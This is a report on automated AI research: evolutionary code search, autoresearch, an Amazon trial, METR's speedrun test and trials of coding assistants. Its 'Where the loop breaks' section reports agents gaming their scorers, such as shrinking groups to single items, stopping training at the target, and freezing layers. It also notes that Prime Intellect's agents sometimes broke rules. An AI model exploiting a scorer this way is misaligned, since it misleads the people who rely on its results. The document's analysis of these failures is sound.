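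Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress update published a year later, says AlphaEvolve has become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days it found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The post doesn't say how well Klarna had tuned the model beforehand, so the size of the gain may be due more to slow original code than to the strength of the search. Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available to customers in July 2026, according to an updated announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

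### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which runs the loop with an ordinary coding agent and three main files. The first file prepares the data and calculates the score, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the model, the training loop and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the model's parameters), and the agent can change anything in it. The third contains instructions that a person writes and revises.

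Each experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on, so lower is better. A change that makes each training step more effective but slower helps only if the gain outweighs the steps lost. The agent keeps a change only if the score improves.

Karpathy left the agent running for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. He then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model. Fortune reported that this cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, by 11%.

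Most of the changes that worked were small. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) mentions new values for the optimiser's constants, an extra scaling factor in the attention layers, and a different random seed, though a gain from a lucky seed is unlikely to help anyone else. Karpathy didn't consider the work groundbreaking, but said that the improvements were real and added up, and that he had missed them when tuning the model by hand.

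According to the software company Apidog, two successive sets of autoresearch changes cut the training time by 18%, from 2.02 hours to 1.65. If the first set accounts for the original 11%, the second cut the remaining time by another 8%. The later changes included improvements to the architecture, such as how the model mixes in information from the previous word fragment.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

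Five-minute experiments are unusually short. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) used autoresearch at Amazon for twelve weeks on experiments that could take up to 19 hours. They ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of a book recommendation system.

One part represents each book as a list of numbers, so that related books end up close together. Its score was how often the six nearest books included the customer's next purchase. Engineers had spent four weeks tuning this part by hand and reached 3.79%. The best version from the search reached 6.90% (1.82 times as high) on the most favourable of 11 test dates, and the average over all 11 was 6.18% (1.63 times as high).

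The basic loop achieved much less. An agent that could change only the settings and architecture reached 3.73%, slightly worse than the engineers' result. Letting it rewrite the whole training program brought the score to 4.17%. Amazon then added a second agent to repair bugs before each run, and the best score rose to 5.48%. The rest of the gain came with a third agent, which suggested a new direction whenever progress stalled. Chandran and colleagues credit the extra agents, but concede that some of the improvement may have come from running more experiments.

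While testing an unrelated change, the agent also noticed that 83% of the books had no purchase data and were therefore missing from the system. Without being asked, it wrote a fallback that represented those books using their text alone. It could spot the gap because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

Chandran and colleagues estimate that the search saved about eight weeks of engineers' work across both parts. This is probably too high, because it includes failed runs and counts the time people would have spent running all 220 experiments, many of which they might never have attempted. Amazon had not yet finished testing either system on real customers, so a better score may not mean better recommendations.

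A good deal of the computing went to waste. About 18% of the compute-heavy runs failed for technical reasons, as did 11 out of 30 in one series of lighter runs. The agents also forgot what they had learned, and tried training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times although their instructions included a note that it didn't work. *Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes another search system, for industrial recommendation models, that deals with this problem by recording approaches that failed as well as procedures that worked.

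### Slow code and well-tuned code

How much a search improves code depends heavily on how good the code was to begin with. Two tests from 2026 gave very different results.

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, without GPUs. The result is the average speedup over the original program. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in *Automating AI Research*, gives the scores:

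| Model | Date | Average speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster, so the test measures how well a model can optimise code that still has a lot of room for improvement. A 52-fold speedup on this test does not mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster, because its engineers have already found most of the easy speedups in their own code.

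The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. In July 2026, METR used the contest to estimate an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and human experts would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the experts only on smaller budgets. METR's test starts from code that experts have already tuned for almost two years.

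METR first estimated the cost of human progress. Two of the leading contributors put their time at about 140 hours for six records that together saved 9.8%. METR combined this with a language model's estimates for the other records and settled on 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% saved. It then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up a March 2026 version that took 85.56 seconds. The agents' budgets had to cover GPU time as well as model use, while the human figure includes only labour.

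GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 saved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At the human rate, spending the full $10,000 would have saved about 4%.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about half of GPT-5.5's saving and 60% of Opus 4.8's. The best contribution was a faster way to load data, which GPT-5.5 found by timing the steps of its own training runs. The maintainer described much of the rest as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

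The dollar figures are quite uncertain, and they depend on how much people need to spend to save 1%. If they need $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. The test also covers only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone. Experiments took 70 to 90% of the budget in most runs, so a more efficient setup would have lowered the agents' costs, but METR doubts that it would have increased the total savings much.

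### What a saving is worth in time

A saving of 1% is easier to judge when compared with the usual pace of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They used the scale to estimate algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. At a rate of about sixfold a year, a model that needs 600 units of compute today would need only 100 a year from now. A fractional saving *x* in training compute is then worth

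$$\text{days of progress} = 365 \times \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-x}\right)}{\ln 6}$$

The logarithms are there because savings multiply. Two savings of 10% leave 81% of the original cost.

| Saving | Size | Days of progress, if it carries over fully |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini | 1% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on the speedrun | 1.5% | 3 |
| Autoresearch, first set of changes | 11% | 24 |
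| Autoresearch, both sets | 18% | 41 |

The exact growth rate matters little. A 1% saving would equal a little over three days of progress if methods improved only threefold a year, and about a day and a half if they improved tenfold.

Each of these is a one-off gain. To make AI progress 10% faster, searches would have to add about 36 days of progress every year, which would take 18 savings of 1%. Doubling the pace would take nearly 180 such savings a year, all of them improvements that people wouldn't have made anyway. A company has many kernels and settings to optimise, so these searches could plausibly produce a marginal speedup. A transformative speedup would require much larger savings or many more of them.

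Of the savings in the table, only the 1% comes from training a frontier model. The others may shrink or disappear at larger scales. The best optimiser settings often change with the size of the model, and autoresearch tuned a very small one. Frontier companies may also already know about some of the improvements. METR (2026) traced the origins of 77 speedrun records, which together made training 31 times faster. It found that ideas imported directly from elsewhere contributed a factor of 6.7, ideas adapted from other work 3.0, and new inventions only 1.6.

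Small models may also be a poor place to look for the most valuable improvements. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the biggest efficiency gains came from innovations whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Such an idea could easily fail a five-minute test. But some improvements carry over to larger models, and the best example began in the speedrun.

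### The apple-picking argument

Muon, an optimiser that speedrun contributors developed in October 2024, cut the record by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It reshapes each update to the model's parameters so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Of the four speedrun records that involved AI systems by April 2026, two cut the time by only about 1% each.

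Cunningham and Shetty compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. An agent is a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but can't reach the top of the tree. A person is slower but can reach all of it. If λ is the share of the apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-(r_H x_H + r_A x_A)} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here *x* is the money spent on human (*H*) or agent (*A*) effort, and *r* is how quickly that spending yields apples. Suppose the agent can reach only the lower half of the apples, and people have already picked half of the low apples and half of the high ones. A quarter of the original apples then remain low down and a quarter high up. With enough money the agent will pick all the remaining low ones, but it will never reach the high ones.

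A company should therefore spend on agents first and then go back to people. Each new model gives a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old rate. Running the agent again won't produce the same gain. In early 2026 Cunningham and Shetty valued one such gain at about a week of professional work in one place and a month in another. The later $3,300 horizon for Opus 4.8 equals about 22 hours of work at METR's rate of $150 an hour, though agents had already helped to tune that code.

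An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect gives the argument some support. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, worked on a version of the speedrun that allows changes to little besides the optimiser and its settings. After about 10,000 runs, the best result needed 2,930 training steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. One of its main components was Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a human contributor had published during the contest. In one phase Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or got stuck on one method.

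Clark replies that AI development may not need many deep ideas, because the field advances mainly by scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The speedrun partly supports this. METR judged that shallow and moderate improvements accounted for a factor of 21 in the total 31-fold speedup, which leaves a factor of only about 1.5 for the deeper ones. One shallow change, little more than a switch to a newly released library, gave a 30% speedup. But the contest measures only the time saved on one small model, so Muon's later use in far larger models doesn't count. The new library was also a sophisticated piece of work that someone else had to build.

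The comparison with Muon also overstates the evidence that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. METR notes that the four AI-credited records look much like recent human ones, and that people shared the credit for all four. One of the systems found that the code had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contributor had noticed. AlphaEvolve went further in mathematics, finding a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method had needed 49 since 1969. Search can evidently go well beyond routine tuning when results can be scored exactly and with little compute.

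Cunningham and Shetty accept that a human discovery can open up new improvements for agents to find, and that frequent model releases may blend the separate jumps into a smooth trend. The process could even sustain itself if the improvements agents find make the next model better at finding more. Whether it does depends on how many improvements are just beyond what each new model can find. The tests above used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so they can't show how much the latest models can find.

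### Where the loop breaks

The loop needs an automatic scorer, and much of AI research doesn't have one. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't take on problems that need manual experiments. No program can grade a research lead's decision to work on sparse attention instead of a rival idea, at least not until someone has done most of the work. Research agents that choose their own methods still need some way to judge the results. At Amazon, the agents never checked whether they had been given the right target. After 150 experiments on the second part of the recommendation system failed to meet all three criteria at once, a person concluded that the criteria conflicted and designed a fix outside the model.

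A scorer can also reward the wrong thing. That second part sorts books into groups, and its main score measured how similar the books in a group were. The agent raised the score by making the groups smaller, until many contained a single book. Amazon had barred the agents from editing the scorer, but that didn't prevent them from exploiting it. In METR's test, Opus 4.8 stopped training the first time it reached the target, and GPT-5.5 froze part of the network just before the end of training. The maintainer rejected both tricks as too brittle. Random variation can also look like improvement, and agents in the research test InnovationEval pursued such false gains.

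Engineers can repeat promising runs, hold back test data, and add rules as they discover new ways of exploiting the scorer. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a second agent to review candidate programs and reject any that exploit the scorer. All of these checks take time or compute, and some require human work.

When each candidate takes a long time to test, the time and money needed for testing become the main obstacle. Autoresearch could run 700 five-minute experiments in about two and a half days. At 15 hours each, typical of Amazon's expensive runs, 700 consecutive experiments would take more than 14 months. Running them in parallel is faster but needs many more chips and gives the search fewer chances to learn from earlier results. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 compute-hours per candidate practical for AlphaEvolve.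 But a company may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it knows whether a change to frontier model training works, as METR points out. Companies can test such changes on small models first, but they then have to guess which savings will hold at full scale. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to have more trouble improving the main training run than improving prompts and the software around a finished model, where a test costs very little.

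## Coding assistants and what trials found about their effect

A programmer reads what a coding assistant writes and decides whether to keep it, so the assistant doesn't need a scorer, as AlphaEvolve and autoresearch do. This makes assistants useful for almost any code, but every suggestion takes the programmer time. Results from controlled trials differ on whether assistants save time overall. In one trial, programmers with an assistant worked more than twice as fast, and in another they took 19% longer.

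### How code completion works

GitHub Copilot went on general release in June 2022 as a kind of autocomplete for code. GitHub (2023) and *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) describe how the early versions worked. Suppose a researcher is writing a script to train a small model, and the script already loads the data. The researcher types the comment "split the data into train and test sets" and pauses.

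1. Gather context. Copilot's software collects code from the current file, and looks through the other files open in the editor for passages that resemble the code around the cursor.
2. Build the prompt. The 2023 version could send the model only about 6,000 characters, so the software ranks the passages and drops the rest. It also labels which code comes before the cursor and which comes after. If a later line already uses the name "test_set", the model can use the same name.
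3. Predict. A language model generates the text most likely to fit at the cursor, anything from part of a line to a whole function.
4. Show. The suggestion appears in grey.
5. Choose. The researcher presses Tab to accept it, or rejects it by pressing Escape or typing something else. A shortcut brings up alternatives, three suggestions at most. Once accepted, the suggestion is ordinary code that the researcher can edit.

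Programmers accepted 5% more suggestions when GitHub gave its coding assistant passages from other open files as context, and 10% more when it included the code after the cursor. Even a poorly matching passage from another file was better than none.

A coding assistant saves the programmer typing and some trips to the documentation, but its drawbacks are harder to see. Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of their own sessions with Copilot and label what they were doing in each of 3,137 short segments. Some of the labels were for work that exists only because of the assistant, such as wording a comment to get a better suggestion, checking a suggestion, or repairing one. Programmers also accepted code they hadn't fully checked, planning to return to it later. Copilot's logs count such a suggestion as a success as soon as the programmer presses Tab. Labelling the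 sessions nearly doubled the estimate of how much time programmers spent dealing with Copilot.

A programmer can therefore accept a high share of suggestions and still lose time. Suppose each suggestion takes 5 seconds to read and saves 20 seconds of typing if accepted, and the programmer accepts one in three. Over 30 suggestions, reading takes 150 seconds and the ten accepted suggestions save 200, a net gain of 50 seconds. If one of the ten contains a mistake that takes five minutes to find, the programmer ends up more than four minutes behind. Mistakes in research code can be especially hard to find. For example, if a dataset contains near-duplicates, splitting it at random will put near-copies of some training examples in the test set, and the script will run without errors but report a score that is too good.

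### From completion to agents

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, programmers also began asking chatbots to explain code, find bugs and write short passages, which they copied into their projects. Copilot and the code editor Cursor added a chat window in September 2023. Assistants began to work as agents in early 2025, according to *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). A developer describes a task, and the agent searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. At first the developer usually watched and approved the changes. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works in the background. A developer assigns it a bug report or feature request, and it opens a draft pull request.

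Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed soon after, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). (OpenAI had earlier used the name Codex for the model inside the original Copilot.) By June 2026, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how three groups used Codex and ChatGPT up to 11 June 2026. The study comes from OpenAI, and its academic co-authors worked on it as paid contractors. The output tokens in the table are the fragments of text that the models generate.

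| | Personal accounts | Company accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Share of output tokens that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions ("skills") that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

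Most people outside OpenAI who used Codex still gave it one job at a time. Inside the company, nearly 29% of users had five or more agents running at once at some point in the week. The median employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June. For the heaviest 1% of users, the daily total was at least about 71 hours, roughly equal to three agents running day and night.

People also began giving Codex larger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of Codex users with personal accounts made a request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more, and by May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated these times from the wording of the requests, so the figures reflect what people asked for, not whether Codex completed it. People tended to hand over the largest piece of work first and then ask for refinements. The first request of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth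 to involve over an hour of human work.

The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Some of the increase came from people switching from chatbots to agents, which generate far more text, so it is not evidence of a 50-fold gain in research. Johnston and colleagues measured usage. To find out whether people get more done, a study would have to compare them with people working without the tool.

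### Trials of completion tools

The best-known figure for Copilot comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they recruited 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random, and let everyone search the web. A programmer had finished when the code passed twelve automatic tests. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the Copilot group needed 55.8% less time and worked 2.3 times as fast.

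The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89% less time. The averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished. The task also suited the tool, because public code contains many simple web servers. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, employed some of the researchers. Other early tests of Copilot gave mixed results. *Dear Diary* (2024) cites an average productivity gain of 42% on programming tasks at ANZ Bank. Mozannar and colleagues cite a test by Vaithilingam and colleagues in which 24 participants preferred Copilot but were not significantly faster with it.

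In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three experiments from 2022 and 2023 on developers' everyday work at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large, unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers, or to some teams earlier than others. Across all 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues estimated that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests a developer completed each week by 26%.

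Cui and colleagues had to correct for the many developers who were offered Copilot and didn't try it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, though reminders later raised this to 42.5%. If the offer raises a group's average output by 10% and 40% of the group take it up, the gain for those who did must be about 25% (10% divided by 0.4). The researchers used a more elaborate version of this calculation. Dividing by a small uptake also magnifies the noise, which was already large because developers complete no pull requests in most weeks. The estimated gain was 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. The combined estimate of 26% has a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

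Cui and colleagues also had data from a second Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Its estimated effect was negative but extremely uncertain, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%. The evidence on code quality is mixed. After developers adopted Copilot, reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of their changes, but code at Accenture compiled successfully less often.

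In a trial in the summer of 2024, Google asked 96 of its engineers to each add a message-logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*). Half of them could use three AI features: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edits code in response to a written request. Engineers with these features averaged 96 minutes, and the others averaged 114. After adjusting for seniority and hours of coding per day, the paper estimated that the features reduced the time by 21%, with a confidence interval from 40% less time to 3% more. It is therefore fairly likely that the features saved time, but how much is uncertain.

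### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR tested newer tools on people who knew their code well. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task.

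The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, which includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported their own times, including time spent on changes after review. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. A speedup in this setting is therefore unlikely, but the slowdown may have been slight.

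The recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they were idle a little more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They also complained that the AI didn't know their projects' unwritten conventions.

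Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the measured effect was a 19% increase in time. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists estimating 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

These developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how much difference AI made. That difference is hard to learn from experience because a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it. Some also found working with AI less tiring, which may have made the work seem faster. People can also underestimate the benefit of AI. The freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, well below the measured gain. Surveys in which people report their own speedup, including METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, could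 therefore be too high or too low.

A common objection is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Willison's blog post *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, named after the paper, pointed out that 56% of them had never used Cursor, and that the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with it did get faster. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that earlier trials had found speedups among people with no more experience than this. He added that heavy AI users might get worse at working without AI, which would make AI look better by comparison.

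The trial gives the objection little support. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. But only one developer was very experienced with Cursor, too few to show what hundreds of hours of practice would do, and Rush accepted that some skills might take that long to learn.

### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

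METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers were switching to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects supplied more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

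METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users stayed away. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

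Leaving out a few tasks that AI greatly speeds up can hide most of its effect. For example, a developer might have eight two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and two tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours each to 2. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a 2.8-fold speedup. If the developer submits only the eight two-hour tasks, the experiment finds no speedup.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

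METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new estimates are more likely too low than too high. This is plausible, since agents had improved and the missing tasks were ones where developers expected AI to help most. But METR bases this judgement partly on conversations with developers, and developers in the first trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. METR calls the data "very weak evidence" about the size of the change.

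As AI tools become more useful, it gets harder to find developers willing to work without them. This problem had already appeared by April 2023, when Microsoft's Copilot experiment ended early because developers in the comparison group were asking for access. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to set tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but that might discourage even more people from taking part.

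### Why the results differ

The trials report their results in different ways, so the last column of the table converts them all to speed or output relative to working without AI.

| Trial | Tools | Work | With AI, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Copilot completion | One small program, written from scratch | 2.3 times the speed |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–2023 | Copilot completion | Ordinary work at three companies | 1.26 times the pull requests |
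| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | Google's completion and editing tools | One set task in unfamiliar code | 1.27 times the speed |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Developers' own tasks in large, familiar projects | 0.84 times the speed |
| METR, from August 2025 | Newer tools, including agents | Developers' own tasks, with some held back | 1.22 times (returning developers) and 1.04 times (new ones) |

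Better tools can't explain the pattern by themselves, because the early-2025 trial had the worst result despite using better models than any trial before it. Task length can't either, because the tasks were roughly similar in length. Without AI, the web server took 161 minutes on average and Google's task took 114, while METR's tasks averaged about two hours.

The amount of existing code differed much more. Copilot's users in the web server test had almost none to work with, while METR's developers had to fit each change into a project that was ten years old on average and that they already knew well. An assistant saves a newcomer a lot of searching but helps less when the developer already knows the code. Within METR's trial, developers lost more time on the tasks they were most familiar with. At Microsoft, newer and more junior developers gained more from Copilot. In the Google trial, senior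 engineers appeared to gain more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The results also depend on what each trial counted as finished work. Code for the web server only had to pass twelve tests, while METR's developers also had to satisfy reviewers who expected documentation, a consistent style and new tests. In a separate check on some of the same projects, METR found that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the main function of a task right but missed some of the other requirements. Such work would be accepted in the web server trial but would need further work to satisfy the reviewers in METR's trial.

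The measured effect also depends on what a study counts. When developers in METR's trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the expected length of the task, but took 19% longer. A study that counted only lines would have reported a large gain. Pull requests are a better measure, but a developer can split one change into two. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable. That seems reasonable over a few months of using autocomplete, but less so once agents can open pull requests themselves.

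METR found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and unreliable AI output. It couldn't rule out ten other factors, and with 16 developers it couldn't separate the causes.

### From faster coding to faster research

Writing code is an early step in making software, and gains at that step shrink by the time the product is finished. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. The study wasn't a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To guard against that, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same test on coding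 tools that don't use AI.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete alone | Autocomplete and both kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 times | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

Each generation of tools added to the total, but 17 times as much code led to only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human work such as review. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and people put in the same effort as before, the later stage grows by a factor of

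$$G = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here θ is the percentage by which the later stage grows when the earlier one grows by 1%, and σ measures how easily extra output from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The GitHub data fit a σ of about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With an illustrative θ of one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

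Developers could get more work through if they spent the time they save on coding on review, but the equation rules this out. Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, but the evidence on use is no more encouraging. New apps have multiplied in some of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them.

In AI research, the equivalent of a release might be an improvement that survives testing and enters the main training run. None of the trials above measured anything like that. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else changes, Amdahl's formula gives an effect on overall research ranging from a 9% slowdown, based on METR's early-2025 figure, to a 39% speedup, based on the web server trial.

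It is also unclear which trial most resembles research. Research involves different kinds of coding, and the same person may do more than one in a week. A researcher trying out an idea may write a short script, run it a few times and throw it away. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects like that. An engineer who changes the code for a frontier training run is in a situation much more like that of METR's developers, working in a large codebase where a subtle bug can ruin an expensive run.

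Researchers at AI companies also work differently from most of the people in these trials. At OpenAI it is common to run several agents at once, so the time saved depends on how many a person can usefully supervise. Axios reported in June 2026 that a growing number of heavy users felt "mentally fried" by trying to do this. Most of the trials timed one task at a time, which can't measure either the extra output or the strain. For a researcher running five agents, a better measure would be the number of sound experimental results per week.

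## How autonomous research agents work

A research agent consists of a language model and a program, often called a harness, that lets the model search the web, edit files and start experiments. AlphaEvolve and autoresearch improve one program that a fixed scorer rates, but a research agent may also have to decide what to test and what the results mean. It can therefore make more kinds of mistakes, and its later steps build on the earlier mistakes.

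### One research cycle

Suppose a company asks an agent to find a form of sparse attention that saves compute without making the model worse. The table divides the work into eight steps, though real agents often go back to an earlier one.

| Step | What the agent receives | What it produces | How a mistake carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read earlier work | The question and a search tool | Notes on known methods | It misses a paper and spends the project on an idea that others have already tried |
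| Form a hypothesis | Its notes | A claim and a predicted result | The claim is so vague that any result seems to support it |
| Write the experiment | The claim and existing code | New code, a dataset and a measure of success | Test examples slip into the training data, so every later score is too high |
| Run it | The code and a compute budget | Scores and logs, or an error message | Training stops early, and a good idea looks bad |
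| Diagnose failure | Logs, errors and code | A suspected cause and a fix | It blames the idea for a bug and drops the idea |
| Interpret the results | Scores and plots | A conclusion | It takes a lucky run for an improvement and builds on it |
| Choose the next step | Its conclusions and the remaining budget | Another experiment, or a decision to stop | It spends the budget refining a false finding |
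| Write up | Notes and plots | A report | It leaves out the failed runs, so readers can't tell how it picked the successful one |

Some of these mistakes are easy to notice. If the code crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but leaked test data doesn't trigger an error. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an audit of AI systems that do research, found data leakage, badly chosen benchmarks, misused metrics and selective reporting of results.

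A bad plan can also waste all the work that follows. *MLReplicate* (2026), a benchmark paper on automated research systems, analyzes the logs of one system with separate planning and coding components. When the planner produced an impossible plan, the coder kept trying to make it work until it ran out of attempts or the hardware failed.

Diagnosis is difficult because a low score can mean a bad idea, a bug or a poor choice of settings. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) gives the example of a training run that breaks down because the updates to the model become too large. A search that uses only the score might abandon the approach, while an agent that reads the training logs can change the settings and rerun it. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that agents usually settle on a single explanation too early, and proposes that they compare several possible causes.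 A correct diagnosis helps only if the agent acts on it. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) warns that a system can finish a polished paper on weak or corrupted evidence if failed trials don't change its later plans.

### The AI Scientist

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that runs the whole research cycle, from an idea to a finished paper. A person chooses the field. The system proposes ideas, searches a database of papers and drops any idea that is too close to published work. It then runs experiments in one of two modes.

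In the template mode, a person supplies working code that trains a small model. The system plans up to five changes to this code and tests them one after another, with a limit of two hours each. If an experiment crashes, a coding tool reads the error and tries up to four times to fix it. A paper costs about $10–15, but many ideas never become papers. In one set of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 51 ideas into 37 papers, and GPT-4o produced 16.

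In the open-ended mode, the system writes its own code and searches a tree of experiments. Each node in the tree holds one experiment, with its plan, code, results and plots. The search has four stages:

1. Get a basic version working.
2. Tune its settings.
3. Run the main experiments.
4. Remove parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter.

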